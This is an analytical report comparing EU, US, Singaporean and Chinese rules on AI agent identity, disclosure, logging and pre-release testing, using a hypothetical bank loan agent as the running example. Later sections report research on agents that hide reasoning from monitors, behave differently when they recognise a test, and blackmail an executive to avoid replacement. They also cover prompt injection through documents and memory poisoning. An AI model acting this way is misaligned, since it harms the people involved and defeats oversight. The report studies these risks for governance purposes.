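*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), an August post, draws on more than 600 formal responses that NIST received. Its main recommendation is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the person or system that operates it. It also warns against relying on human approval to make up for weak access controls, because reviewers get tired and an agent that can ask its user questions might ask for a password.

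In the same post, NIST concedes that consumer agents are a harder problem. A shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if she has given it her password. Standards bodies are in the early stages of developing credentials for such agents.

NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September. They are useful for steps 2 to 6 above, though they cover tokens in general, not just those used by agents. The October post by Booth and three colleagues added design principles for agent identity systems. The example system was not yet available by mid-November. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and the centre was still inviting feedback before drafting a project description.

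A separate NIST project will adapt SP 800-53, the institute's catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, each of which selects and adjusts controls for one type of system. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, and many companies choose to. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. As of 20 October, when NIST renamed the project, it had published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft of either agent overlay.

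Some commentators expected NIST to publish an interoperability profile for agents in late 2026. The NCCoE's project page did not list one in mid-November, so it would be risky for companies to plan around it. In the meantime, they can use the existing catalogue, which has controls for least privilege and for identifying software services.

### Singapore's guidance for organisations

IMDA's voluntary framework recommends that each agent have a unique identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department responsible for it. It also recommends that the organisation record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) overstates the framework's force by saying that it "requires" a verifiable identity for each agent.

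IMDA recommends least privilege for tools as well as data. For instance, a coding assistant may not need web search if it already has the documentation it uses. Users should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, and the organisation should record each delegation. So the loan officer's €50,000 limit would also be the upper limit for her agent, and the bank could set a lower one.

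IMDA also acknowledges that current systems fit agents badly. Many have fixed permissions and are designed for one identifiable user, while an agent may serve several users or create sub-agents as it works. Singapore and NIST give very similar advice, and a bank that implemented the six steps above would follow most of the advice from each.

### China's interconnection standard and registration platform

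China's work focuses more on how agents from different companies recognise one another. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation released a national standard on agent interconnection. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that it has seven parts, covering topics from the overall architecture to identity codes and tool use. The aim is a unified identity system for all AI agents. Cao calls the standard a guideline and mentions no penalty for ignoring it.

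The registration platform followed on 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Science and Technology Daily's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026) describes it as a platform for registering agents' identities and resolving their codes across different systems. Resolving a code means looking up the agent it refers to. The article does not mention any duty to register.

Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary convention at the same event. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) presents it as a way to carry out the Implementation Opinions' call for industry self-regulation. The convention's eight commitments include better systems of trust between agents and shared infrastructure for connecting them. The signatories agree to supervision by industry bodies and the public, which is much weaker than supervision by a regulator.

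It is early to judge the platform. Connections between different companies' agents are still in technical trials, according to Ao Li of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helped draft the convention (Science and Technology Daily, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, 2026). Ao wants a credible organisation to provide identity management and other shared services. Ao also wants trials in specific settings to find out whether there is real demand and what the whole system would cost.

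An identity code would help the credit bureau identify which company's agent had sent a request, but would not by itself show whether that agent had permission to close an account. The Implementation Opinions leave companies to work out how to enforce such permissions.

### The EU's indirect route

The EU AI Act has no rule on agent identity. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. For the loan agent, such attempts would include hiding instructions in a payslip or using a stolen key to redirect payouts. A provider that gave the agent one permanent key with access to everything would find it hard to argue that the system's security was appropriate.

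Article 15 of the EU AI Act is less helpful when nobody attacks the agent. If an agent with excessive permissions deletes a customer's file by mistake, the article's protections against unauthorised third parties do not apply. Article 15 also covers resilience to errors, and the Act's separate duty to manage risks could lead a provider to restrict the agent's permissions, but neither provision mentions least privilege.

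Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not generally require the logs to identify the agent or the person who authorised it. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match. A provider could probably comply with the wording of Article 12 and still be unable to tell which of five sub-agents had changed a file.

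Detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, require financial firms to limit generic and shared accounts and to ensure that users can be identified for their actions. The rules were not written with AI agents in mind, so it is debatable whether an agent is a "user". But if a bank lets an agent work under an officer's login, it can no longer tell whether the officer or the agent made a payment, which the rules seem meant to prevent.

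| Framework | Identity | Permissions and delegation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No specific rule | Only as far as cybersecurity and risk management require | Binding for high-risk systems; from December 2027 for lending |
| NIST's identity work | A separate identity for each agent, tied to its operator | Least privilege; long delegation chains remain an open problem | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework | A unique identity linked to a person, department or supervising agent | Least privilege; generally no more than the user's own authority; a record of each delegation | Voluntary |
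| China's standard and Opinions | Identity codes, with a platform to look them up | Agents should stay within the user's authorisation | The standard is a guideline by Cao's account; the Opinions do not bind companies by themselves |

### State registries and open credentials across borders

The main alternative to a central registry is for firms to issue credentials that anyone can check. Kroehl, whose company MolTrust runs such a system, uses two open standards from the World Wide Web Consortium, one for identifiers that the holder controls with a secret key and one for signed credentials that list what the holder may do. In Kroehl's sample credential, a shopping agent can place orders but cannot open the shop's administration pages or delegate its permission. The agent has spending and rate limits, can act only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time, and loses its authority after three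 months. The credential also includes an address where a shop can check whether the issuer has revoked it.

In principle, a registry and open credentials can work together because they establish different facts. Anyone can create an identifier of the kind Kroehl uses, and it proves only that the holder controls a key. A registry can connect the identifier to a legally registered company. The company can then sign a credential that lists the agent's permissions, which change too often for a national registry to track. If a German retailer's agent orders parts from a Chinese manufacturer's agent, the retailer could look up the seller's code on the Chinese platform and check that the manufacturer signed the credential allowing its agent to offer a discount.

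For this to work in both directions, the Chinese manufacturer would also have to accept a German agent that has no Chinese code. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议* (2026), a proposal for international cooperation published in July, supports open standards and mutual recognition, but also calls for respecting differences in countries' data rules and governance models. It does not commit China to accepting foreign firms' credentials, and no other government has to accept China's codes.

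Website certificates show that this kind of trust can cross borders and can end abruptly. Browsers accept certificates from issuers in many countries, but a shared technical format does not guarantee acceptance, because each browser's maker decides which issuers to trust. In 2015 Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state-run registry, after a company it had certified issued unauthorised certificates for Google's websites. A similar decision about agents could stop their orders and payments.

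Open credentials do not remove the need for a central service either. Kroehl acknowledges that one organisation runs MolTrust's registry. The system is also designed to refuse an agent if it cannot reach the address for checking revocations. This is safer for payments, but a blocked connection between two countries could stop trade between agents with valid credentials. MolTrust's system has run since March 2026, which shows that the technology works, but governments and rival firms may not accept it.

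Agreements between particular firms or industries are more likely to work soon than a universal system. A bank and a foreign credit bureau could accept each other's credentials by contract and record the national code where one exists. For agents dealing with each other for the first time, governments or large platforms would have to agree on whose credentials count.

### What a delegation chain proves in law

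A complete chain of credentials is good evidence that someone with the officer's login gave the agent a particular permission, that the agent passed part of it on, and that the payment system accepted it at a certain time. It does not show that the agent did what the officer meant, or that she was the one who logged in, since someone may have stolen her login. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly differentiate "between human intent and agent execution". To produce such records, the bank would need to keep the officer's instruction as well as the tokens.

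The legal value of a delegation chain depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A delegation chain can help to prove that attribution. In the EU, a court cannot reject a token as evidence merely because it is electronic, but the court decides how much weight to give it. A company that wants more certainty could put a qualified electronic seal on the authorisation, which creates a presumption under EU law that the document came from the company and is unaltered. In China, the Hangzhou court's view that AI cannot act as anyone's representative suggests that a chain would be more useful as evidence of what the company itself had agreed to.

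Narrow permissions make better evidence than broad ones. An officer who authorised the agent to "handle today's loans" could plausibly deny approving a particular payout, but she could hardly do so if the token named the applicant, the account and the amount. Limits that outsiders can read may also affect who bears a loss, although the chain does not allocate responsibility by itself. A seller that accepts a €12,000 order from an agent whose credential limits orders to €5,000 will struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to place it. The seller has a much better case if the limit exists only in the buyer's internal settings.

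## What an agent must disclose and record

Another company's software can use a credential to identify who is behind an agent, but a person who reads the agent's email or answers its call never sees the credential, so Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a notice that people can understand. Other articles require logs so someone can later check what the agent did. The notice is already required for most agents that deal with people, but the logging duties cover only high-risk systems and start in December 2027 for lending.

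### Whom an agent must tell

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. Like the Commission's draft on high-risk systems, the guidelines are not binding, but national authorities can fine firms that breach the article up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small firms).

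Suppose the bank's loan agent emails an applicant's employer to confirm her salary. The clerk who reads the email is not a customer of the bank and may not know that the bank uses AI. According to the European Commission, the agent must tell the clerk that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. Article 50(1) only requires that people be informed that they are dealing with an AI, so a court might not enforce the requirement to disclose whom the agent is acting for.

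For email, the European Commission gives the example of an AI label at the top of the message. On the phone, the agent should say that it is an AI at the start of the call. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions, a hidden digital mark or a vague word such as "assistant". Each new person must be told, so if a clerk passes the call to a manager, the agent has to say again that it is an AI.

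One prominent notice per person is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice and complaints. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. It should identify itself to the person who gave it the task at key steps, such as when it seeks authorisation or reports back.

Article 50(1) does not require a notice if an employee properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it as the main correspondent. The bank's drafting assistant is therefore exempt when it helps staff write to customers. But the European Commission warns providers not to avoid disclosure merely because a person could step in. The exception for cases where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI is also narrow, as there must be "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot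 open to the public.

Article 50(2) also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that detection tools can recognise. This includes the text of an agent's email. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

### When the other party is an agent

If software reads the email to the employer, the bank's duty depends on whether a person is also likely to see it. The European Commission excludes exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not intended to reach a person. The loan agent can therefore query the credit bureau's agent without a notice or a mark. If the bureau's agent shows the message to a clerk, the exclusion no longer applies.

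The bank will often not know in advance whether its agent will deal with a person or only with software. When a provider cannot reliably tell, the Commission wants the agent designed and instructed to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to deal with a person. Conventus Law called a similar rule in the May draft a meaningful expansion of the Act, because it would require disclosure when contact with a person is plausible, not only when it is certain. The simplest way to comply is to put a notice on every outgoing message, since the notice does no harm if only software reads it.

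The EU's transparency guidelines contain a long paragraph on agents and mention them in several other places. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), lists the wording on agents among the main additions to the May draft. Nair (2026), in *The EU Published Three Transparency Documents in Six Weeks*, argues that neither the guidelines nor two related documents address agents, which is wrong about the guidelines. The article's byline, "Forkast mind", suggests that an AI wrote it.

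Nair asks where disclosure belongs when an agent researches a topic, drafts a document and submits it to another company's platform. The guidelines cover much of this question. The agent's reasoning and browser actions don't need to be marked, but the document does if people will read it. The agent must identify itself to anyone it is likely to deal with at the other company, and to its own user at the key steps.

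A narrower version of the criticism is correct, because Article 50 does not require an agent to tell another agent what it is or whom it represents. The article protects people, so the European Commission could hardly have used guidelines to create a duty between machines. When the bank's agent caused the false default at the credit bureau, Article 50 would not have entitled the bureau's agent to any notice, even though a borrower's mortgage depended on the exchange. The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity with electronic attestations held in the EU's digital identity wallets, but it does not require this.

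### Disclosure outside the EU

Singapore's voluntary guidance on informing users is similar. IMDA recommends telling users in the interface, at the point of interaction, that they are dealing with an AI agent. It also recommends explaining what the agent may do and decide, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if it malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision.

China has had binding labelling rules since September 2025. They require visible labels on some AI-generated content, including text from services that imitate human conversation or writing, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. In the United States, NIST's framework does not require companies to disclose anything, but some state laws do. In California, for example, a company may not use an undisclosed bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something.

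### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer monitor its operation

Apart from remote biometric identification, the article does not list what an entry must contain.

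Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

Both duties cover only logs under the firm's own control. The bank runs the scaffolding, so it has the record of tool calls. The model maker may have a record of what the model received and produced, and the credit bureau has one of what its agent changed. None of these articles requires the firms to make their logs match, so an investigator might be unable to connect the three records reliably, even if each is accurate.

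Six months can also be too short. The woman with the false default discovered it after two months, but if she had applied for a mortgage a year later, a firm that kept records only for the six-month minimum would have deleted the evidence. US lending rules generally require lenders to keep an application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. Keeping records longer adds to storage costs, however. With 2,000 loans a day and 15 tool calls each, the bank's agent produces about 5.5 million tool-call records in six months.

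European standards may eventually specify what to log. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on human oversight also covers logging, and that another draft covers only logging by AI systems. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This fits the first purpose in Article 12, since a provider that cannot trace a change cannot tell whether it is a substantial modification.

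### Tracing in Singapore, China and the United States

IMDA gives the most specific advice. It says organisations should log and trace each step of an agent's work, including exchanges between agents. It recognises that the volume of logs makes it hard to find anything useful, so it suggests prioritising high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. It also advises preventing anyone from deleting the records of an agent's failures.

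Point 7 of China's Implementation Opinions, in Geopolitechs' translation, calls for exploring "verifiable and traceable mechanisms for agent behavior in key application scenarios", using blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards) and related technologies. It does not define the key scenarios or specify what to record. On 1 July, a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The older Cybersecurity Law imposes a binding duty on network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

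In the United States, the OCC (2026) includes "Documentation & Auditability" among the 16 components of its framework for bank examiners, but covers it in less than a page. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue is more concrete. Its control on audit records specifies that each record should include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. However, the control was not written for agents, and each organisation chooses which events to log.

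### A trace that an outsider can follow

To reconstruct a task with many steps, an outsider needs to know what someone asked for, what the agent planned, what it did and who allowed it. The table shows a simplified log of one €4,000 payout. "Named" means the framework mentions this kind of record, and "implied" means one of the framework's stated aims would be hard to achieve without the record. Both labels are judgements about general wording, particularly for the EU.

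| Log entry | EU AI Act, Article 12 | Singapore | China's Opinions | NIST SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 Instruction from officer 114: pay out loan 7731 | Implied | Named | No | Organisation decides |
| 10:02:13 Plan: check account, ask for approval, pay | No | Named | No | Organisation decides |
| 10:02:14 Credential: agent L-07 for officer 114, limit €4,000 | No | Named | Implied | Identities named; limit not named |
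| 10:02:16 Tool call: look up account for loan 7731. Result: name matches | Implied | Named | Implied | Event and outcome named; inputs not named |
| 10:03:40 Approval: officer 88 approves payment | No | Implied | Implied | Organisation decides |
| 10:03:41 Tool call: pay €4,000 to that account. Result: accepted | Implied | Named | Implied | Event and outcome named; inputs not named |
| Versions in use: model 4.1, instructions 52 | Implied | Implied | No | Organisation decides |

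Only the EU rules will bind the bank, and they do not specify any entries that its records must contain. A bank that followed Singapore's voluntary advice would have most of what an investigator needs in its records.

The log must record each tool's inputs and results as well as its name. An entry such as "Payment tool called, success" does not show which account received the money. The log must also contain the model's original output, because running the same model again with the same instructions may give a different answer. The version numbers help an investigator find out whether a fault began with an update.

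A real log would also need to record which memories the agent used and where each came from. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. The log would also need a task number that every company involved attaches to its own entries. IMDA points to OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, which can carry such a number from one system to the next.

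### Whether written reasoning is a reliable record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning may not explain the action. In one of IMDA's case studies, the company Dayos uses an agent to handle routine support tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. The agent produces a chain of reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.

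In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the reasoning omitted the hint, it usually read like an ordinary solution, so a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect that the hint mattered.

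Written reasoning can still reveal a lot of misbehavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid being flagged by that monitor, it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

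These results are compatible. A model that has to work through a difficult plan in writing tends to reveal the plan, whereas a small influence, such as a hint, can affect an answer without appearing in the text. In a loan decision, for example, the agent might write that it refused an applicant because of her income when her postcode was the deciding factor. The models in both studies are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

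The bank should keep the reasoning as a lead for investigators, but rely on the tool calls to establish what happened. Even an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong, as the browser agent's was about its shopping cart. To find out why the agent refused someone, the bank can rerun the case several times with one fact changed, such as the postcode, and compare the results. This also matters legally, because US lending law requires a lender's stated reasons for a refusal to be the ones it actually relied on.

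### Logs and the right to erasure

A full trace of an agent's work on a loan application contains payslips, account numbers and perhaps remarks about an illness. The EU's GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, erase it on request. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

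The conflict is limited because the right to erasure does not apply to data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. From December 2027 the bank can therefore refuse to erase log entries that the AI Act requires. But it would struggle to justify keeping a complete copy of the payslip in every entry that mentions it.

It is better to keep the payslip in a separate store, with its own deletion date, and have the log refer to it by number. The bank can then erase the document and keep the sequence of events. But if the payslip contained hidden instructions that misled the agent, erasing it also removes the evidence. The bank could reduce this problem by keeping full inputs for a few months and the sequence of events for longer, and by suspending deletion once someone disputes a decision.

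Undeletable logs are harder to reconcile with the GDPR. IMDA wants failure records to be impossible to delete, and China's Opinions suggest using blockchain. European data protection authorities advised in 2025 against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles. A company can satisfy both sides by permanently recording only the sequence of events and keeping names and documents out of that record. However, a reference number still counts as personal data as long as the company can link it to someone.

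### Central logs and Chinese data law

China's rules on exporting personal information make it difficult for a bank that operates in all four jurisdictions to keep all its logs in one place, such as Frankfurt. China classes information about financial accounts as sensitive. Under rules from March 2024, a company that exports sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 people in a calendar year generally needs a standard contract or a certification. For 10,000 people or more, it needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China.

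If 200 of the bank's 2,000 daily borrowers were in China, it would reach that threshold in 50 days. Transfers necessary to perform a contract with the person, such as an international payment, are exempt, but a central log mainly serves the bank's convenience. Letting engineers in Frankfurt read a log stored in Shanghai would also count as an export, because the rules cover remote access from abroad. Chinese credit bureaus must in any case store and process in China the information they collect there.

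Moving the central log to Shanghai would create the same problem in the other direction, because EU law restricts transfers of personal data to China. In 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for unlawfully transferring European users' data there.

The practical approach is to keep a separate log in each jurisdiction, in the same format, and to share only totals and alerts that identify nobody. Headquarters could then see, for example, that failed payments in China had doubled, and staff in China could investigate the individual cases. Cross-border investigations would still be slow, because Chinese law prohibits companies from giving personal information stored in China to foreign courts or enforcement agencies without official approval. An EU authority might therefore be unable to see the records for the part of a task carried out in China.

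### Full traces and trade secrets

A full trace can also reveal the bank's lending thresholds, its instructions to the agent and details of a supplier's software. Trade secrets are a weak reason to keep the trace from regulators, because under the AI Act authorities can demand a high-risk system's logs from its provider and must keep confidential information secret.

The person affected by a decision has a more limited right. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

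Secrecy between companies makes logging harder. Some model makers provide only a summary of their model's reasoning, partly to prevent competitors from copying it, so the bank cannot log the original. The credit bureau may also refuse to show the bank how its agent interpreted a request. The bank should therefore agree on access to logs in its contracts before anything goes wrong. If a supplier will not share its records, the bank can still log every message it sends and receives.

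## Testing an agent before release and after it changes

Testing is supposed to find an agent's mistakes before release, while a log helps explain them after they happen. But even if the bank tests its loan agent thoroughly in March, the results may be out of date by June because the agent's model, tools or memory may have changed.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before anyone sells it or puts it into service. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including lending, the provider does the assessment itself and no outside body checks it. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside body is sometimes required. For the loan agent, the bank would have to:

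1. Manage the risks (Article 9). The bank identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them. It must test the agent before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.
2. Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness (Article 15), and state the accuracy in the instructions for use.
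3. Write the technical documentation (Article 11). This covers the design, the signed and dated test reports, and any changes that the bank has planned in advance.
4. Check its own quality management system and documentation, then sign a declaration that the agent complies (Article 47). The bank keeps the declaration for ten years.

The Act leaves the thresholds to the provider. One bank could require correct credit limits in 99% of test cases and another in 95%, and both could sign the declaration. An authority might later decide that 95% was not appropriate, but neither bank can look up the right figure beforehand.

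### Progress on the harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are meant to make words like "appropriate" testable. The European Commission reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, is known to have reached this stage. It was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so a company could follow it well and still build an agent that often sets the wrong credit limit. It therefore changes rather little for an engineer, although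 CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies that wrote it, announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "This standard changes everything".

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went to national members for comment in May, is closer to what engineers need. It has clauses on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". This is defensible, since an error rate that is tolerable for marking exams may be too high for lending. It also means two banks could both follow the standard and release agents with very different error rates.

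Other standards are further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the draft on logging, about six months before the lending rules apply. In April, Nannini and colleagues reported that the drafts on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity had not yet reached public comment. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, 18 standards have been published and 35 are in development.

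To save time, the standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the first round of comments and voting is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that any comments are then left for the next version. CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that such shortcuts could undermine consensus. The shortcuts could also leave agents poorly covered at first, since an objection about agents might not change the text that companies have to use in 2027.

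### Twenty steps at 99%

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes about 82% of its 20-step tasks without an error. An agent that processes 2,000 loans a day, with 20 steps per loan, would make at least one error on about 364 of them. To get 99% of loans entirely right, it would need about 99.95% accuracy per step.

Tests of single steps cannot show whether errors in different steps are independent. If each step scores 99%, the share of loans free of errors could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It would be 80% if no loan contained more than one error, and could reach 99% if the errors all occurred in the same few loans, perhaps because a badly scanned payslip caused errors in every later step.

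Testing whole loans measures the result directly. If the agent completes 300 representative test loans without a failure, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the agent fails once, the bank needs about 475 test loans in total to support the same claim.

Article 9 does not specify whether a provider's thresholds should apply to steps or to whole tasks. Since the agent's purpose is to make loans, applying them to whole loans seems the better reading, but a provider could be tempted to report whichever figure is more favorable.

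### Testing advice in the other frameworks

Singapore's framework deals with this problem most directly. IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow, including whether it follows policy and calls the right tools. It advises repeating the tests, because an agent may behave differently each time it does the same task. It also advises testing sub-agents separately and together. IMDA then recommends releasing the agent gradually, for instance to a few users or with a few tools, and continuing to monitor and test it. The framework is voluntary, and IMDA sets no pass mark.

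The Measure function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, is more general. Organisations should show how a system performs in conditions similar to those in which they will use it, document where the results may not apply, and monitor the system in production. They should also involve assessors who did not build it. The EU does not require this for the loan agent, so the bank's own developers could run every test.

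NIST's newer work can help a tester decide which attacks to try. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on attacks on agents, includes a new index of them, and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). A company could use the index as a checklist, with at least one test for each relevant attack, but it would still have to write the tests and decide how many failures to accept.

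China's Implementation Opinions provide for tests and recalls of agents in sensitive sectors, but leave the details to regulators. Recalling a software agent would presumably mean disabling a version or returning to an earlier one. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued in September 2026, pays more attention to agents than earlier versions. It is not mandatory, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow.

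China has a numerical pass mark for chatbots. In a 2024 document on the security of generative AI services, known as TC260-003, the national cybersecurity standards committee asked providers to test with a random sample of at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. An engineer can build that test and get a clear result, but it grades only single answers, so an agent that passes could still make mistakes such as paying the wrong person.

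The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers the model an agent runs on rather than the agent itself. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet the binding duties for models with systemic risk. In the passages the European Commission lists as concerning agents, signatories assessing a model consider how well it can act autonomously and plan over long periods, which tools it can access, how closely people oversee it and how it interacts with other AI systems. Their evaluations must use scaffolding and tools that match the model's expected use. The code's examples of safety measures include ways to identify models and monitor incidents among agents.

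These evaluations test for large-scale harm, such as help with cyberattacks, so a good result gives the bank little information about wrong credit limits. The bank has to test the complete agent even if the underlying model has passed every test in the code.

### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 suggest several reasons why an agent may do worse in use than in testing. The simplest is that automatic grading misses things people care about. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source software to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. Even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgements, about half of the changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests were not good enough to accept. The test score therefore overstated how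 much of the agents' work was ready to use, although the agents might have produced acceptable code if they had been able to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would.

The test may also be faulty. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on a set of airline customer service tasks, because for some requests the correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged. The bank could make the same mistake by including many applications that the agent should refuse. Running a do-nothing agent through the test suite is an easy way to check.

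Average scores can hide inconsistency as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two benchmarks and measured, among other things, whether an agent gave the same result when it repeated a task. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. That finding supports IMDA's advice to repeat tests.

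A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models and people both found tests of agents easier to recognise than tests of chatbots.

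A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model control of a fictional company's email, where it found that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not control what the model believed, so something else may explain part of the difference. The scenario was also contrived, and the model is now old. Still, a bank would be unwise to treat good behaviour in an obviously artificial test as proof that an agent will behave well with real customers.

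Attackers can also keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A security test that tries each attack only once therefore greatly underestimates the risk from persistent attackers.

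None of these studies compared the same agent's error rates in pre-release tests and in ordinary use. The bank could do this for its own agent. It might first run the agent on real applications without acting on its decisions, and compare them with those of loan officers. It could then give the agent 1% of applications, or 20 a day, with staff checking every loan. Reaching 300 loans would take 15 days. If the agent failed far more often than in testing, the bank would know, before expanding the agent's use, that its tests were poor.

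### Changes that require a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or the purpose it was assessed for (Article 3(23)). When a system continues to learn after release, the resulting changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation (Article 43(4)).

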